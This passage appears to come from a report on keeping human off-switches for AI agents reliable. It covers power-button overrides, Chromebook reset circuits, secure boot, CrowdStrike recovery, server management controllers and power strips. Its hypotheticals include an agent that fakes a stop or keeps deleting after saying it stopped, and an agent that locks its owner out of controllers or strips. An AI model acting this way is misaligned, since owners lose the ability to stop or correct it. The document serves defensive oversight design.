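Weng built a prototype of the part that analyses commands and tested it on two public collections. The first test used 1,330 commands from a catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix tools. The prototype found a specific danger in 405 of them and marked another 792 as impossible to inspect, but it would have let the remaining 133, or 10%, run without asking for approval. All 133 used tools on the prototype's trusted list. The second test used 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype asked for approval of 95.9% of these, and it marked 87% of the total as impossible to inspect, mostly because the tool was not on the list. A longer list would reduce the number of approval requests but let more dangerous commands run.

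A person who has to approve nearly every command will soon stop reading the questions, so the prototype is not ready for everyday use. Weng also assumed that the trusted path and the barrier forcing every action through the checker would exist, but built neither, and did not test whether people understand the descriptions. The proposal is still useful as a specification. The checker could also serve as an off-switch's actuator by refusing every action once the user pressed stop. Weng considers the trusted path weakest in a text window on a machine shared with the agent and strongest out-of-band. For a user of smart glasses, an out-of-band path might be a second device whose screen and buttons the agent does not operate.

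AI models are good at explaining commands, so another model could reasonably add an explanation for the user, provided that a conventional program controls what runs and displays the basic facts. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that operating systems and hardware can enforce a rule every time, but if a model follows it 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%.

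### Learning that a stop is needed and that it worked

None of these controls does anything until somebody uses it. In 2008 the Lower Merion School District gave its students MacBooks with software that let officials take pictures through the camera. Over the next 18 months, officials captured more than 30,000 images. Brocker and Checkoway recount that the first sign was the green camera light, which came on briefly with every picture, and that some teachers covered their own cameras. The light worked as a warning because the officials' software did not control it, but the warning was weak, since nobody could tell from a flicker who was taking the picture or why.

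The user of an integrated agent needs a more detailed warning of this kind. For every payment, a bank could send an alert to a phone the agent does not operate, and an email provider could do the same when someone deletes many messages. These alerts need to arrive without the user asking for them, because a user who suspects nothing has little reason to open a log, and an agent that has misunderstood its task may honestly report that all is well.

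False confirmation that a system has stopped can be worse than no confirmation. If the OpenClaw agent had reported that it had stopped but kept deleting, Yue would probably not have run to the Mac mini. The owner of a phone with a faked shutdown might carry it into a private meeting. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on a display that showed too small a dose when patients had received far too much.

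An independent check can also mislead, because some checks can show that a phone is on but not that it is off. If a home router shows the phone exchanging data, the phone is on, but a lack of traffic proves little because the phone may be using the mobile network.

Even a radio signal from an iPhone does not show whether the phone is on. Since 2021, owners have been able to locate an iPhone after switching it off, because some of its wireless chips keep running without the main processor. ZecOps's researchers endorsed another researcher's advice never to "trust a device to be off", at least until its battery is out, but few people can easily remove an iPhone's battery. A small lamp wired to the main processor's power supply would show the owner whether the processor was still running, whatever appeared on the screen.

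## The power button, the Chromebook reset circuit and recovery from read-only code

When a PC stops responding, most people hold down its power button until the screen goes dark. This long press makes the hardware turn the computer off whatever the operating system is doing, whereas a brief press signals the operating system to shut down.

Both behaviours come from ACPI, a standard for how operating systems and hardware manage power together. Under the UEFI Forum's *ACPI Hardware Specification*, a short press only notifies the operating system, which then shuts down or goes to sleep, depending on its settings. A short press is the better way to turn off a healthy computer because it gives programs a chance to save their work and close their files.

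It also relies on the operating system to pass on the button press. A user on the Linux kernel mailing list reported that pressing the power button froze a PC, and traced the problem to a change in the code that handles the button. With an older version of that code, the PC didn't freeze, but it didn't turn off either. An agent with administrator rights could cause similar trouble just by changing what the button does in the computer's settings.

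### Holding the button for four seconds

If the user holds the button for four seconds or more, the hardware turns the computer off unconditionally. ACPI calls this a *power button override* and provides it for systems that have hung. In older Intel designs, a separate chip next to the processor handles this shutdown, according to Intel's *Event Input Signals and Their Usage*. In the Core Series 3, the processor package includes this function. The datasheet from Intel (2026) still specifies that the shutdown has "no dependence on processor or any other subsystem", which presumably means it doesn't wait for the parts of the processor that run software.

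Intel explains the reason for such a design in its account of overheating. A dangerously hot processor sends a signal that turns the computer off within about a microsecond, without the usual exchange of messages between components. At that temperature, the components around the processor may have stopped working properly, so a shutdown that waited for their replies might never happen. Similarly, a shutdown might never happen if it waited for a reply from an agent that had hung or taken over the operating system.

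Holding the power button for four seconds forces a shutdown by default, but on Intel's chips the start-up firmware can set any period from 4 to 14 seconds, and the shutdown may take another 1.3 seconds to begin. The period also rises to 9 or 10 seconds while the computer is finishing certain shutdowns, because people often hold the button to try to wake it. Anyone who doesn't know their machine's setting should therefore hold the button for about 16 seconds before concluding that the button has failed.

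The override puts the computer into a state called *soft off*, in which no programs run but a little of the hardware keeps power so that the button can turn the computer on again. In ACPI, "mechanical off" means that the power is physically disconnected. A broken wire between the button and the chip would leave the computer running, so the override is not fail-safe in the strict sense, although the UEFI Forum describes it as "fail-safe".

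Not every computer has the override. The UEFI Forum recommends it but doesn't require it. The forum's ACPI standard also has a reduced form, for mobile and some newer designs, that replaces many of the fixed hardware features with software. Such a device may still have its own hardware override, but a buyer can't infer this from its following ACPI. Microsoft also lets manufacturers tell Windows that their override takes ten seconds or longer.

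Some manufacturers let the owner disable the override. NCR's *Enabling ONESHOT* describes a firmware setting that does this on the company's point-of-sale computers. NCR offers it because a four-second press forces an uncontrolled shutdown, which can corrupt the operating system. That is a sensible worry in a shop, where a cashier may lean on the button, but with the override disabled, somebody has to cut the electricity to stop a frozen computer. On a computer with an integrated agent, keeping the override is usually worth the risk of a corrupted disk. The owner should also set a firmware password, so that the agent can't easily change the setting after a restart.

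### The Chromebook reset circuit

Chromebooks, the laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, have a more elaborate version of the PC's power-button override because the user may want to do more than turn the machine off. Reinstalling the system or removing its usual protections, for example, requires a keyboard. On a typical laptop, a small chip called the *embedded controller* reads the keyboard and reports each key press to the main processor. This chip runs its own software, and an attacker who replaced that software could fake key presses.

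Chromium's *Keyboard-Controlled Reset Circuit*, from the open-source project behind ChromeOS, describes the solution. A simple circuit watches the keyboard independently of the embedded controller. It includes a *flip-flop*, a component that stores a single bit, so it is always either set or clear. A reset proceeds as follows:

1. The user presses the power key and F3 together. (On some convertible models, it is the power and volume-up buttons.)
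2. The circuit detects the combination and sends a reset signal straight to the embedded controller. The embedded controller controls the power to everything else, so the whole computer resets.
3. The same signal clears the flip-flop.
4. The embedded controller starts again in *read-only firmware*, start-up code that software running on the device cannot alter.
5. In an ordinary start, this code checks the controller's newer, rewritable firmware and hands over to it. Just before it does so, it sets the flip-flop.

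Once the flip-flop is set, only the key combination can clear it; the embedded controller cannot. The main processor can read the flip-flop over a wire to check which firmware is handling the keyboard. If the flip-flop is clear, the embedded controller is still running its read-only firmware, and the key presses it reports are real. Once it is set, the rewritable firmware has taken over, and the key presses might be false.

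Suppose an attacker has replaced the rewritable firmware and wants to turn on *developer mode*, in which a Chromebook will run software that Google has not signed. Users normally turn it on by pressing Ctrl+D on the recovery screen. The attacker's firmware can send the main processor an exact imitation of Ctrl+D, but the read-only code set the flip-flop before that firmware started, so the main processor rejects the command. Somebody has to press the reset keys to clear the flip-flop, which also ends the attacker's program.

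The user reaches the recovery screen by adding the Escape key to the combination. The embedded controller then stays in its read-only firmware and signals the main processor to start in recovery mode. The user can give further commands by keyboard, which the main processor can reasonably treat as coming from a person.

This is a stronger form of physical presence than a button that only sends a message to software. In the draft *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* for the US standards agency NIST, Regenscheid (2017) uses the term *unambiguous physical presence* for a local user whom malware cannot impersonate. A command from a remote console doesn't count. Regenscheid suggests using dedicated buttons, or accepting commands only early in the start-up process, before malware can run. The Chromebook circuit combines the two approaches.

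Requiring physical presence does not stop an attacker who is in the room. Chromium's *Developer Mode* acknowledges that the designers cannot prevent somebody with a soldering iron from replacing the chip that holds the read-only firmware, perhaps in as little as five minutes. They tried instead to make quicker attacks about as slow and conspicuous, so when somebody turns on developer mode, the Chromebook spends five minutes erasing the local data before it can be used. The requirement protects the owner much better against an agent that acts only through software, because the agent can't hold down two keys, although it might persuade a person to do so.

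The reset leaves the battery connected. A laptop owner can't unplug a sealed battery the way a desktop owner can unplug the power supply, so Chromium describes an optional *battery cutoff*. The user holds the reset combination, unplugs the charger and keeps holding for at least ten seconds. In the preferred design, a wire connects the circuit to the controller inside the battery pack, which disconnects the battery. The alternative is to force off the transistors in the charging circuit that connect the battery to the computer.

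Chromium included the cutoff partly to handle power supply faults. A badly made USB device, for example, can make the main power regulator shut down and stay off until it loses power completely. The cutoff would also suit an owner who doubts that a dark screen means the device is off, since a phone can fake its own shutdown. It lets the owner cut power to the parts that stay on in soft off without using a screwdriver, but it is unfortunately optional.

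### Secure boot

A reset is not much use if the computer then starts the same altered software. *Secure boot* is meant to prevent this by checking the digital signature on each piece of software before it runs. The manufacturer signs its software with a private key that never leaves its control, and the device holds a matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot create one. If anyone changes even one character of the software, the signature no longer matches.

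Chromium's *Firmware Boot and Recovery* sets out a typical chain of checks:

1. The processor starts a short program in read-only memory, the *boot stub*, which contains the manufacturer's public key.
2. The boot stub checks the signature on the main firmware. If the check fails, it tries a second copy.
3. The main firmware checks the signature on the operating system's kernel, and again there is a second copy to fall back on.
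4. If both copies fail at either stage, the computer starts its recovery firmware instead.

The chain must begin in read-only memory because nothing comes before the boot stub to check it. If an attacker who controlled the operating system could rewrite the boot stub, they could make it approve any software, and every later check would be worthless. Chromium's designers proposed a memory chip with a pin that the manufacturer can wire to make part of the chip read-only. They considered this nearly as secure as permanently read-only memory, since anyone able to open the case and rewire the pin could also replace the whole chip.

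The manufacturer can't correct mistakes in read-only code after selling the device, so Chromium's designers kept the recovery firmware simple. They left out networking because it would have required drivers, Wi-Fi passwords and perhaps a web browser for the login pages of public hotspots, and all of it would have had to be right on the day the device shipped. If network recovery didn't work, a user would find out only when they needed it to repair the computer.

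A valid signature proves who issued a piece of software and that nobody has changed it since. But an old version with a known security flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker could install it and exploit the flaw. *Rollback protection* prevents this. If version 8 fixed a flaw in version 7, the device can record 8 as the lowest acceptable version and refuse version 7 from then on.

But going back to an older version is also the obvious remedy for a bad update. Regenscheid's draft calls for devices to block unauthorised rollback but allow it through a special procedure, which might require the user to be physically present. This seems the right compromise for agents too. If an agent begins to misbehave after an update, its owner may well want to restore an earlier version, but neither the agent nor anyone who has hijacked it should be able to do so.

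### Recovery from a signed USB drive

Chromium's recovery firmware loads a fresh copy of the system from a USB drive or memory card. The user makes the drive on a second computer, ideally before anything has gone wrong. The recovery firmware checks the signature on the drive's contents with a public key in its own read-only memory, and loads them only if the signature is valid. The recovery software then repairs the firmware and the operating system, and erases the local data.

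Because of the signature check, the user doesn't need to trust the second computer very much. An agent running there could spoil the download but could not produce an altered system that the Chromebook would accept. If the user plugs the drive into an infected machine that is still running, malware might erase the drive, and the user would have to make another, but the malware could not use it to get back in.

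A drive with a physical write-protect switch avoids even this inconvenience, provided that the drive itself enforces the switch. According to Chromium, the tab on an SD card only indicates that the card should not be written to, and the computer's software can ignore it.

The user must also be able to start recovery without waiting for a failed check. In Chromium's example, a system has a valid signature but was built for a different type of processor, so every check succeeds and the computer still doesn't work. The recovery keys start the read-only recovery firmware directly, without relying on the rewritable software to determine whether the computer needs repair.

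The 2017 draft organises measures like these into three groups, and NIST kept them in the final guidelines, SP 800-193, published in May 2018. *Protection* keeps unauthorised changes out of the firmware, for example by accepting only signed updates. *Detection* finds changes that got in anyway, for example through the signature checks at start-up. *Recovery* restores a good copy, either automatically or when an authorised person demands it. A PC needs all of these in more than one place because it may contain tens or even hundreds of small controllers with their own firmware, in parts such as the disk, the network card and the graphics processor. A controller that can't check or repair itself may rely on another to do so.

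The scheme is still in use. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for secure firmware, is based on it, and *Signed Recovery*, a guide to PC firmware, lists technologies for each of the three groups. The draft's most useful requirement for off-switches is that software running under the operating system must not be able to interfere with the code that performs protection, detection or recovery. An integrated agent normally runs under the operating system, so a computer that meets this requirement can be repaired without the agent's cooperation.

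### What remains after a reset

NIST's scheme covers only firmware and its critical settings. An agent's owner has to worry about more than these, and different kinds of reset remove different things.

| Action | What it stops or removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the power button | Every program running on the computer | Everything on the disk, including an agent that starts automatically |
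| Restarting with secure boot | System software that somebody has altered | Correctly signed software and the user's files |
| Recovering a Chromebook from a signed drive | The installed system and local data | Software in the recovery image, and anything in online accounts |

Secure boot does not protect against a misbehaving agent that the manufacturer has signed. Suppose a laptop maker builds an agent into the operating system, and an update makes it delete files it should only move. The agent still starts normally because its signature is valid. If the owner reinstalls the system, the recovery drive may contain the same agent, and rollback protection may block the previous version. The owner of an ordinary laptop could only turn the agent off in the settings or wait for the manufacturer to fix it. A Chromebook's owner could also switch to developer mode and install another operating system,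 but would lose the usual protections.

Online accounts are the larger gap, because recovery erases only what is stored on the computer. Chromium's designers were willing to erase all local data because anything the user cares about "should be in the cloud anyway". They advised against letting users keep the data, since malware can persist in a bookmark or a network setting. But an agent's saved instructions, memories and scheduled jobs may also be in the cloud, and they will come back as soon as the owner signs in. If an attacker has planted a false instruction in those memories, the clean computer will download it again. Recovery also does not stop an agent that runs in its provider's data centre.

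The owner should therefore use another device to revoke the agent's access to important accounts before signing in on the repaired computer. Regenscheid warns that recovery can destroy the evidence of an attack, and recommends keeping a copy of the altered software where practical. The disk that recovery erases may also hold the only full record of which files the agent changed. Holding the power button stops the damage on that computer and leaves the disk as it is, so the owner can copy what matters before reinstalling.

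### Repairing Windows by hand after the CrowdStrike failure

All of these methods work only if a person can get to the machine. In July 2024 a faulty update showed how hard this is when there are millions of machines. The update was for Falcon, a program made by the security company CrowdStrike that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *To Our Customers and Partners* (2024) attributed the failure to a defect in a Falcon update for Windows computers, not a cyberattack. Affected computers crashed, and many then crashed again every time they restarted.

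Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations that run critical services. TechTarget reported that the failure halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, and that its effects continued into the following week.

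Signature checks could not have prevented this, because the update really did come from CrowdStrike. The company found the defect quickly and issued a fix, but a computer that crashes while starting may not stay up long enough to download one. Some customers did succeed by restarting their machines repeatedly. For the others, Microsoft's *KB5042421* gave instructions that can be condensed as follows:

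1. Hold the power button for ten seconds to turn the computer off, then turn it on again.
2. Work through several menus to start Windows in *safe mode*, which loads only the essential software.
3. If the disk is encrypted with BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, enter its recovery key. An employee could look this up by signing in to a company account on a phone.
4. Open a command window, find the faulty CrowdStrike file and delete it.
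5. Restart the computer.

The repair began with the hardware override and ended with the deletion of a single file. None of it was difficult for a technician, but somebody had to do it on each machine. If every one of the 8.5 million had needed ten minutes of a person's time, the total would have been about 1.4 million hours, or roughly 700 years of full-time work. (The ten minutes are only an illustration, and some machines recovered more easily.)

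Microsoft soon released a tool that put most of the steps on a USB drive. Microsoft's *KB5042429* (2024) describes two versions. One started a small, separate copy of Windows from the drive and deleted the file automatically, but might require the BitLocker key. The other was less likely to need the key, but someone had to sign in on the machine with an administrator's password and run the repair. Where USB drives could not be used, perhaps because a security policy had blocked the ports, computers could load the repair from a server on the local network. They generally had to be connected by cable to the same section of the network as the server, and some needed a change to their firmware settings first.

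Recovery can also depend on the BitLocker key, which is easy to overlook. Encryption is meant to stop a stranger from starting the computer from a USB drive and altering its files, but it also stops an owner who doesn't have the key. If an organisation had stored its keys only on a Windows server that was also crashing, it would have faced a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. Someone whose recovery key is in an email account that only their agent can open would face the same problem. A printed copy of the key in a drawer is a good solution.

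CrowdStrike stopped sending updates of this kind while it changed its testing. The Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024) reports that the company planned to resume on 7 August and gave customers a choice of how their machines would receive them. An organisation that tries each update on a few computers first is less likely to have to repair all of them at once, and the same is true of updates to an agent.

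### Quick Machine Recovery

Regenscheid had already noted in the draft that some users would prefer fully automatic recovery because it is faster in a mass attack, while others would want an administrator to look at the machine and decide what to do. After the CrowdStrike failure, Microsoft added an automatic recovery method, Quick Machine Recovery, to Windows 11.

According to Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery*, when Windows repeatedly fails to start, the computer switches to the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate system for repairs. This system connects to the internet, searches Windows Update for a remedy, installs any it finds and restarts the computer. If Windows still won't start, the process begins again. If there is no remedy, the computer either offers the older repair tools or keeps checking at intervals, depending on its settings. If this feature had existed in July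 2024, Microsoft could have published one fix, and many of the affected machines might have repaired themselves overnight.

That would have depended on several conditions. The recovery environment has to start properly, with working network hardware. The network has to be wired or use an ordinary Wi-Fi password, because Quick Machine Recovery does not yet support other kinds, such as office networks where each employee signs in separately. Windows Update has to be available, and Microsoft must already have diagnosed the fault and published a fix. Microsoft describes the feature as "best-effort".

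Quick Machine Recovery is on by default for home computers and for Windows Pro machines that no organisation manages. On managed machines, an administrator has to turn it on. CrowdStrike's customers mostly had managed machines, so a similar failure today could still require staff to repair many computers in person. Microsoft's caution is understandable, since many organisations want to control what changes on their computers, but administrators should decide whether to turn the feature on before they need it.

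Quick Machine Recovery's most important limitation against a misbehaving agent is that it starts by itself only when Windows fails to start. An agent that empties its owner's inbox on a computer that starts normally will not trigger it. Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows* explains that the user can also start it by hand from the recovery menu, but it will look only for fixes to known, widespread start-up problems. It is a way to get many broken computers working again, so the owner of a single misbehaving agent still needs the power button and a recovery drive.

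An update can also break the recovery environment. Microsoft acknowledges in *October 14, 2025—KB5066835 (OS Builds 26200.6899 and 26100.6899)* (2025) that a routine security update stopped USB keyboards and mice from working there. They still worked in Windows itself, so an owner would not have noticed the fault until the computer failed and they tried to use the repair menu. Microsoft fixed the fault with another update.

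Chromium's designers made their recovery firmware read-only so that a faulty update could not break it, but this also meant they could not correct it later. Microsoft can update the Windows recovery environment at any time, and an update can either improve or damage it. An owner who depends on the Windows version should start it occasionally, particularly after a major update, to check that the keyboard works, and should make sure the BitLocker key is available.

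## Server management controllers that can cut a machine's power

Almost every server has a second, much smaller computer on its motherboard, called a *baseboard management controller*. HPE's version is called iLO, and Dell's is called iDRAC. Through the controller, an administrator in another city can turn the server on or off, see its screen, type commands and replace its firmware. Administrators can therefore often do remotely the kind of repair that technicians did by hand on Windows computers in July 2024, when they had to go to each machine.

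A controller typically has its own processor, memory, storage and sensors, and runs a small version of Linux (Lambert, 2016). According to the US National Security Agency, it is "independent of the server's operating system" and keeps working even when the server is shut down (NSA, 2023). The power supply feeds the controller through a separate standby line, which is live whenever the server is plugged in. According to security researcher HD Moore's slides for the 2026 Black Hat conference, the controller also keeps its own list of user accounts, and only cutting the mains power turns it off.

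The controller is a good off-switch for an agent on a distant server because it works without the server's operating system. It can still cut the power if the agent has frozen the operating system or taken it over. The encrypted remote login that an OpenClaw owner might use needs a working operating system on the server.

### From the administrator's request to the power circuit

Administrators give controllers commands through two standard interfaces. IPMI is the older one, and Redfish, which uses ordinary web requests, is its modern counterpart. With Redfish, a forced power-off on a controller that runs the open-source software OpenBMC goes roughly like this:

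1. From another computer, the administrator signs in to the controller and sends a reset request of the type "ForceOff".
2. The controller's web server translates the request into a command for the program that manages the server's power, as OpenBMC's *state management and external interfaces* describes.
3. That program sends a signal along a wire to the motherboard's power circuit, much as a finger on the power button would.
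4. The circuit turns off the main supply. The processor stops, and so does every program on it, but the standby line stays live.
5. A second wire shows the controller whether the main supply is on, and the controller updates its record of the server's state.
6. The administrator asks the controller for that record.

The last step, checking the machine's power state, is easy to skip because the controller has already sent a reply that looks like success. That reply shows only that the controller has accepted the job. Lenovo's *POST*, a page of instructions for programmers, advises waiting five seconds before checking.

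Redfish also has a "GracefulShutdown" request, which relies on the operating system to shut the server down. IPMI tools offer the same choice between forced and orderly shutdown. In HPE's *ipmi_power*, "off" is immediate, while "soft" uses ACPI, like a short press of a PC's power button. A server that has hung may never complete an orderly shutdown, so an administrator can request one, wait a minute or two, and then force the power off.

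*press the power button for a long time* (Chen, 2021) describes a server that stayed on after Chen, who was setting up OpenBMC, held down its power button for more than four seconds. This should have forced the power off, but the log showed only that the controller had begun an orderly shutdown. Five minutes later a timer ran out, and the controller recorded the server as on. The power supply's fan was still turning and the processor's heatsink was hot, which was better evidence than the log that the server was still on.

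Another developer, Jason Bills, replied that holding the button should cut the power in hardware while the controller only monitors it. But OpenBMC lists separate wires for the button and the outgoing power signal, and relies on a pass-through in the controller chip that the start-up software has to keep enabled. On a server built this way, even the physical power button may depend on correct setup of the controller. Chen found the problem by testing the button, and anyone who plans to rely on a power button should test it too.

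The controller's report that the server is off is good confirmation, because the server's own software doesn't write it. OpenBMC's *X86 power control* sets the goal that the controller should either produce the requested result or log an error. However, the controller is then reporting on its own success, so if it is faulty or an intruder controls it, the administrator needs other evidence, such as a meter on the server's power cable.

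### Where the separation breaks down

A controller ideally has its own network port, cabled to a management network that ordinary servers can't reach. But Kerner (2026) reports in *Out of band, out of mind* that many servers ship with one port that the server and the controller share. According to Moore's DEF CON slides, the server's own network chip then picks out the controller's messages and passes them on. The network switch at the other end of the cable applies the same rules to both machines. A stop command sent this way is only partly out-of-band, because it travels through a component of the server it is supposed to stop.

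The server and the controller also have an internal connection, which lets a technician setting up hundreds of new machines configure each controller from the server's operating system. According to Moore's slides, software on the server can use this connection to add an account to the controller or set a password. An agent with administrator rights on the server might therefore lock its owner out of the controller, perhaps just by removing accounts that looked unused. Separate network cables don't prevent this. *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, from runZero, the security company Moore co-founded, points out that the server and the controller are "the same physical machine". Owners should turn off the internal connection or make it read-only where the manufacturer allows this.

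A server's management controller often accepts the same credentials through IPMI, Redfish and its web page, according to *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026). If an organisation also uses one password for all its controllers, an agent that finds the password in a configuration file on one server can control the power of every server.

Many organisations leave their controllers easy to reach over a network. Moore found 86,000 on the public internet, and 54% of them had at least one of the flaws he studied, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. In a second survey, of more than 120,000 controllers inside company networks, 29% had at least one critical flaw. This survey is more relevant to agents, because an agent that works for a company usually starts inside its network. If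 ordinary servers can connect to the controllers, an agent on any of those servers can too.

Vertiv's *When BMC fails* raises the more basic objection that a controller shares its hardware, its power supply and often its network with the server, so it can fail along with the machine it should rescue. Vertiv recommends a separate device that connects to each server's text console, a kind of product it sells. The objection is stronger for recovery than for stopping, since a server with a dead power supply has already stopped. The controller fails as an off-switch if it hangs while the server keeps running, and somebody then has to cut the mains power.

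### The 2023 guidance and the MegaRAC flaw

In June 2023 the NSA and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published advice on securing these controllers. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* quotes it at length. Its main recommendations are:

- Replace the default passwords as soon as possible, and give each administrator a separate account.
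- Put the controllers on an isolated virtual network, limit which computers can contact them, and limit or block their access to the internet.
- Check for updates every month or quarter, because the updates that an operating system installs don't cover the controller.
- Watch for unexpected changes to the controller's firmware.
- Secure an unused controller too, since somebody may connect it one day by accident.

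The two agencies warned that antivirus programs and similar tools are ineffective against a compromised controller, which runs outside the operating system they protect. One day earlier, CISA's *BOD 23-02* (2023) had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove exposed management interfaces from the internet or put strict access controls in front of them within 14 days of their discovery. The directive names iLO and iDRAC as examples of such interfaces.

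The recommended virtual network is cheap to set up and keeps most servers from reaching the controllers. But it runs over the same switches and cables as the main network, so it may go down with it, as emergency access did at Facebook and Rogers.

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's controller firmware, which many server makers use. Anyone who could reach an affected controller could take full control of it without a password. The flaw was in a Redfish interface intended for the server itself, and AMI gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. On 25 June CISA (2025) added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Federal agencies had until 16 July to fix it or stop using the product, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*.

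Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that this was the first controller flaw in CISA's catalogue. An attacker could use the flaw to install malicious software beneath the operating system, permanently damage the hardware, or make a server restart repeatedly until somebody went to the machine. Eclypsium, which sells protection against firmware attacks, describes thousands of servers caught in such restarts only as a possibility. CISA's listing is firmer evidence that attackers were using the flaw.

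An intruder who takes over a controller can turn the server back on each time its owner turns it off. The NSA also lists disabling secure boot among the possible abuses. Without secure boot's signature checks, a restart may not return the machine to a known state.

Researchers have kept finding flaws in these controllers. An NVIDIA team found 18 in AMI firmware that data centres commonly use, and NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* notes that the company's own AI servers, such as the DGX H100, rely on such controllers. Kerner reports that Moore's total for 2026 was 123 confirmed vulnerabilities across eight vendors, and that most of the vulnerabilities still had no fix in August. In September runZero disclosed critical vulnerabilities in OpenBMC, whose code anyone can inspect.

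A controller is still the best way to stop most remote servers. The most likely problems with an agent are crashes and mistakes, and a controller with current firmware on a well-isolated network can handle both. But the controller is itself a complete computer, with a web server, user accounts and remote control of the keyboard and screen, so the last-resort off-switch should be something simpler.

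### Remotely switched power strips

A switched power strip is a row of sockets, each with a relay that can be switched over the network. Data centres mount these strips in the same racks as the servers. Turning off a socket cuts the power to everything plugged into it, including the server's standby line and its controller. Operators can therefore also use the strip to remotely restart a controller that has hung or does not carry out commands.

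| Method | What it needs from the server | What stays on |
|---|---|---|
| Orderly shutdown through the controller | A working operating system and a working controller | The controller |
| Forced power-off through the controller | A working controller and power circuit | The controller |
| Switched socket | Nothing | Nothing, if every power cable is off |

The strip can't signal the operating system to save its work, read the server's disk, replace its firmware or create an account on it. An intruder who takes over the strip can still turn servers off and on, but can't use it to install software on them. The strip also has far fewer functions that could contain programming mistakes.

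Larger servers usually have two or more power supplies, often plugged into different strips so that the server keeps running if one strip fails. Turning off a single socket may therefore leave the server on. If the socket is mislabelled, the administrator will cut the power to a neighbouring machine instead. When the power returns, some servers start automatically, along with any agent set to start with the server. The owner should choose the setting that keeps the server off until somebody presses the power button.

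Some power strips measure the current at each socket. A reading of zero on every cable to a server is strong evidence that the server is off, and neither the server nor its controller can falsify the reading.

A strip with a network connection still has its own software and password. Redfish began as a standard for servers, but GSI's *RedFish* notes that it now covers power strips too. One program can then manage the servers, the controllers and the strips, perhaps with one set of credentials, so a single mistake or stolen password could disable both off-switches. A strip intended as the last resort should have a different password from the controllers and, if possible, a different network.

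### Agents that administer servers

In 2025 and 2026, companies and volunteers released software that lets AI agents manage servers. Much of it uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect a language model to outside tools. A program called an MCP server holds the credentials and turns the model's requests into commands to the equipment.

These tools differ in how much control they give an agent. Stacklok's *mcp-redfish* describes one that can only list servers and read data from them. *Redfish MCP Server*, by the developer carlosedp, describes another that can turn servers on and off and manage the controllers' user accounts and permissions. A tool for Cisco's controllers marks power and firmware changes as requiring confirmation, according to Glama's *cimc mcp*.

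Large suppliers mostly rely on their systems' existing permissions. Nutanix, which sells software for running company data centres, released an MCP server in August 2026 for assistants such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Virtualization Review's *Nutanix Launches MCP Server for AI-Driven Cloud Operations* (2026) reports that customers' existing security and access policies still apply. HPE's *Munch and Learn GreenLake MCP* (2026) describes a similar approach for the company's cloud management service.

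Existing permissions are a reasonable start, but most organisations wrote them for human administrators. They usually let a senior administrator turn off any server and delete any account. An agent that inherits this role controls the off-switch for the machine it runs on and the list of people who may use it. Suppose its owner asks it to remove old accounts from 400 controllers. One account, which nobody has used for two years, belongs to the person on call for emergencies. The agent deletes it as instructed, and nobody notices until that person needs to turn off a server and can't log in.

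If administrators get used to working through the agent, their shutdown commands also start to pass through it. Someone who types "turn off server 12" to the agent is in the same position as the wearer of the smart glasses, even though server 12 has an excellent controller. To use the controller directly, they need to know its address, have a working account and remember how to operate it, and all three are easy to lose when an agent does the daily work.

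There is a good case for letting agents use controllers, because an agent that can read a failed server's console and restart it may restore service within minutes, even at night. *Proposal*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, would put a language model on a small machine inside the out-of-band network, where it could work even when the main network was down. The model would suggest commands, and a human would approve each one. But the machine would also connect to the main network, the consoles and the controllers, joining paths that administrators keep separate so that they don't fail together. Anyone who wanted to stop the model would need yet another access path.

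Published advice on agents and server controllers is scarce. The 2023 guidance predates these products and is about malicious intruders, though separate accounts and a short list of permitted computers would restrain an agent just as well. Red Hat comes closest to a usable policy with its MCP server for OpenShift, which is software that runs applications across many machines. The MCP server only reads data unless an administrator enables changes. Administrators can also disable all destructive operations, block access to stored passwords, and see in the logs which actions came through the MCP server.

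A sensible policy for server controllers would give the agent its own account, which could read everything and perhaps restart a named list of servers. That list would leave out the machines that run the agent and the MCP server. The agent would not be able to manage accounts, change firmware or reach the power strips. If a command needed confirmation, a person would confirm it on a screen outside the agent.

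The network should also block the agent's machines from contacting their own controllers, because permissions alone don't protect against flaws like the one in MegaRAC, which let people in without an account. At least two people should hold emergency accounts for the controllers and the strips, with the passwords stored where the agent can't read them. A few times a year, one of these people should use an account to turn off a server that the agent is running on, without the agent's help, and check the current at the socket.

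## Emergency networks that failed with the main network at Facebook and Rogers

An emergency account on a server's management controller is useless if its holder can't connect to the controller. Many large companies keep a separate, out-of-band network for such connections. Facebook in 2021 and the Canadian telecoms company Rogers in 2022 both lost their emergency access along with the main network. Their engineers couldn't reach systems they urgently needed to control, and the companies had to send people to the equipment. Neither outage involved AI agents.

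### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over a private "backbone", tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable connected by routers (machines that direct network traffic). According to Facebook (2021), the outage began during routine maintenance, when a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity disconnected the entire backbone instead. Facebook's tool for catching such mistakes had a bug that let the command through.

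The failure then spread to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a server. Facebook ran its DNS servers in smaller facilities outside the main data centres. As a precaution, a DNS server that lost contact with the data centres would stop announcing its address to the rest of the internet. This rule makes sense when only one facility has a bad connection, because the others can answer instead. On 4 October all the DNS servers lost contact at once and withdrew their addresses, so nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

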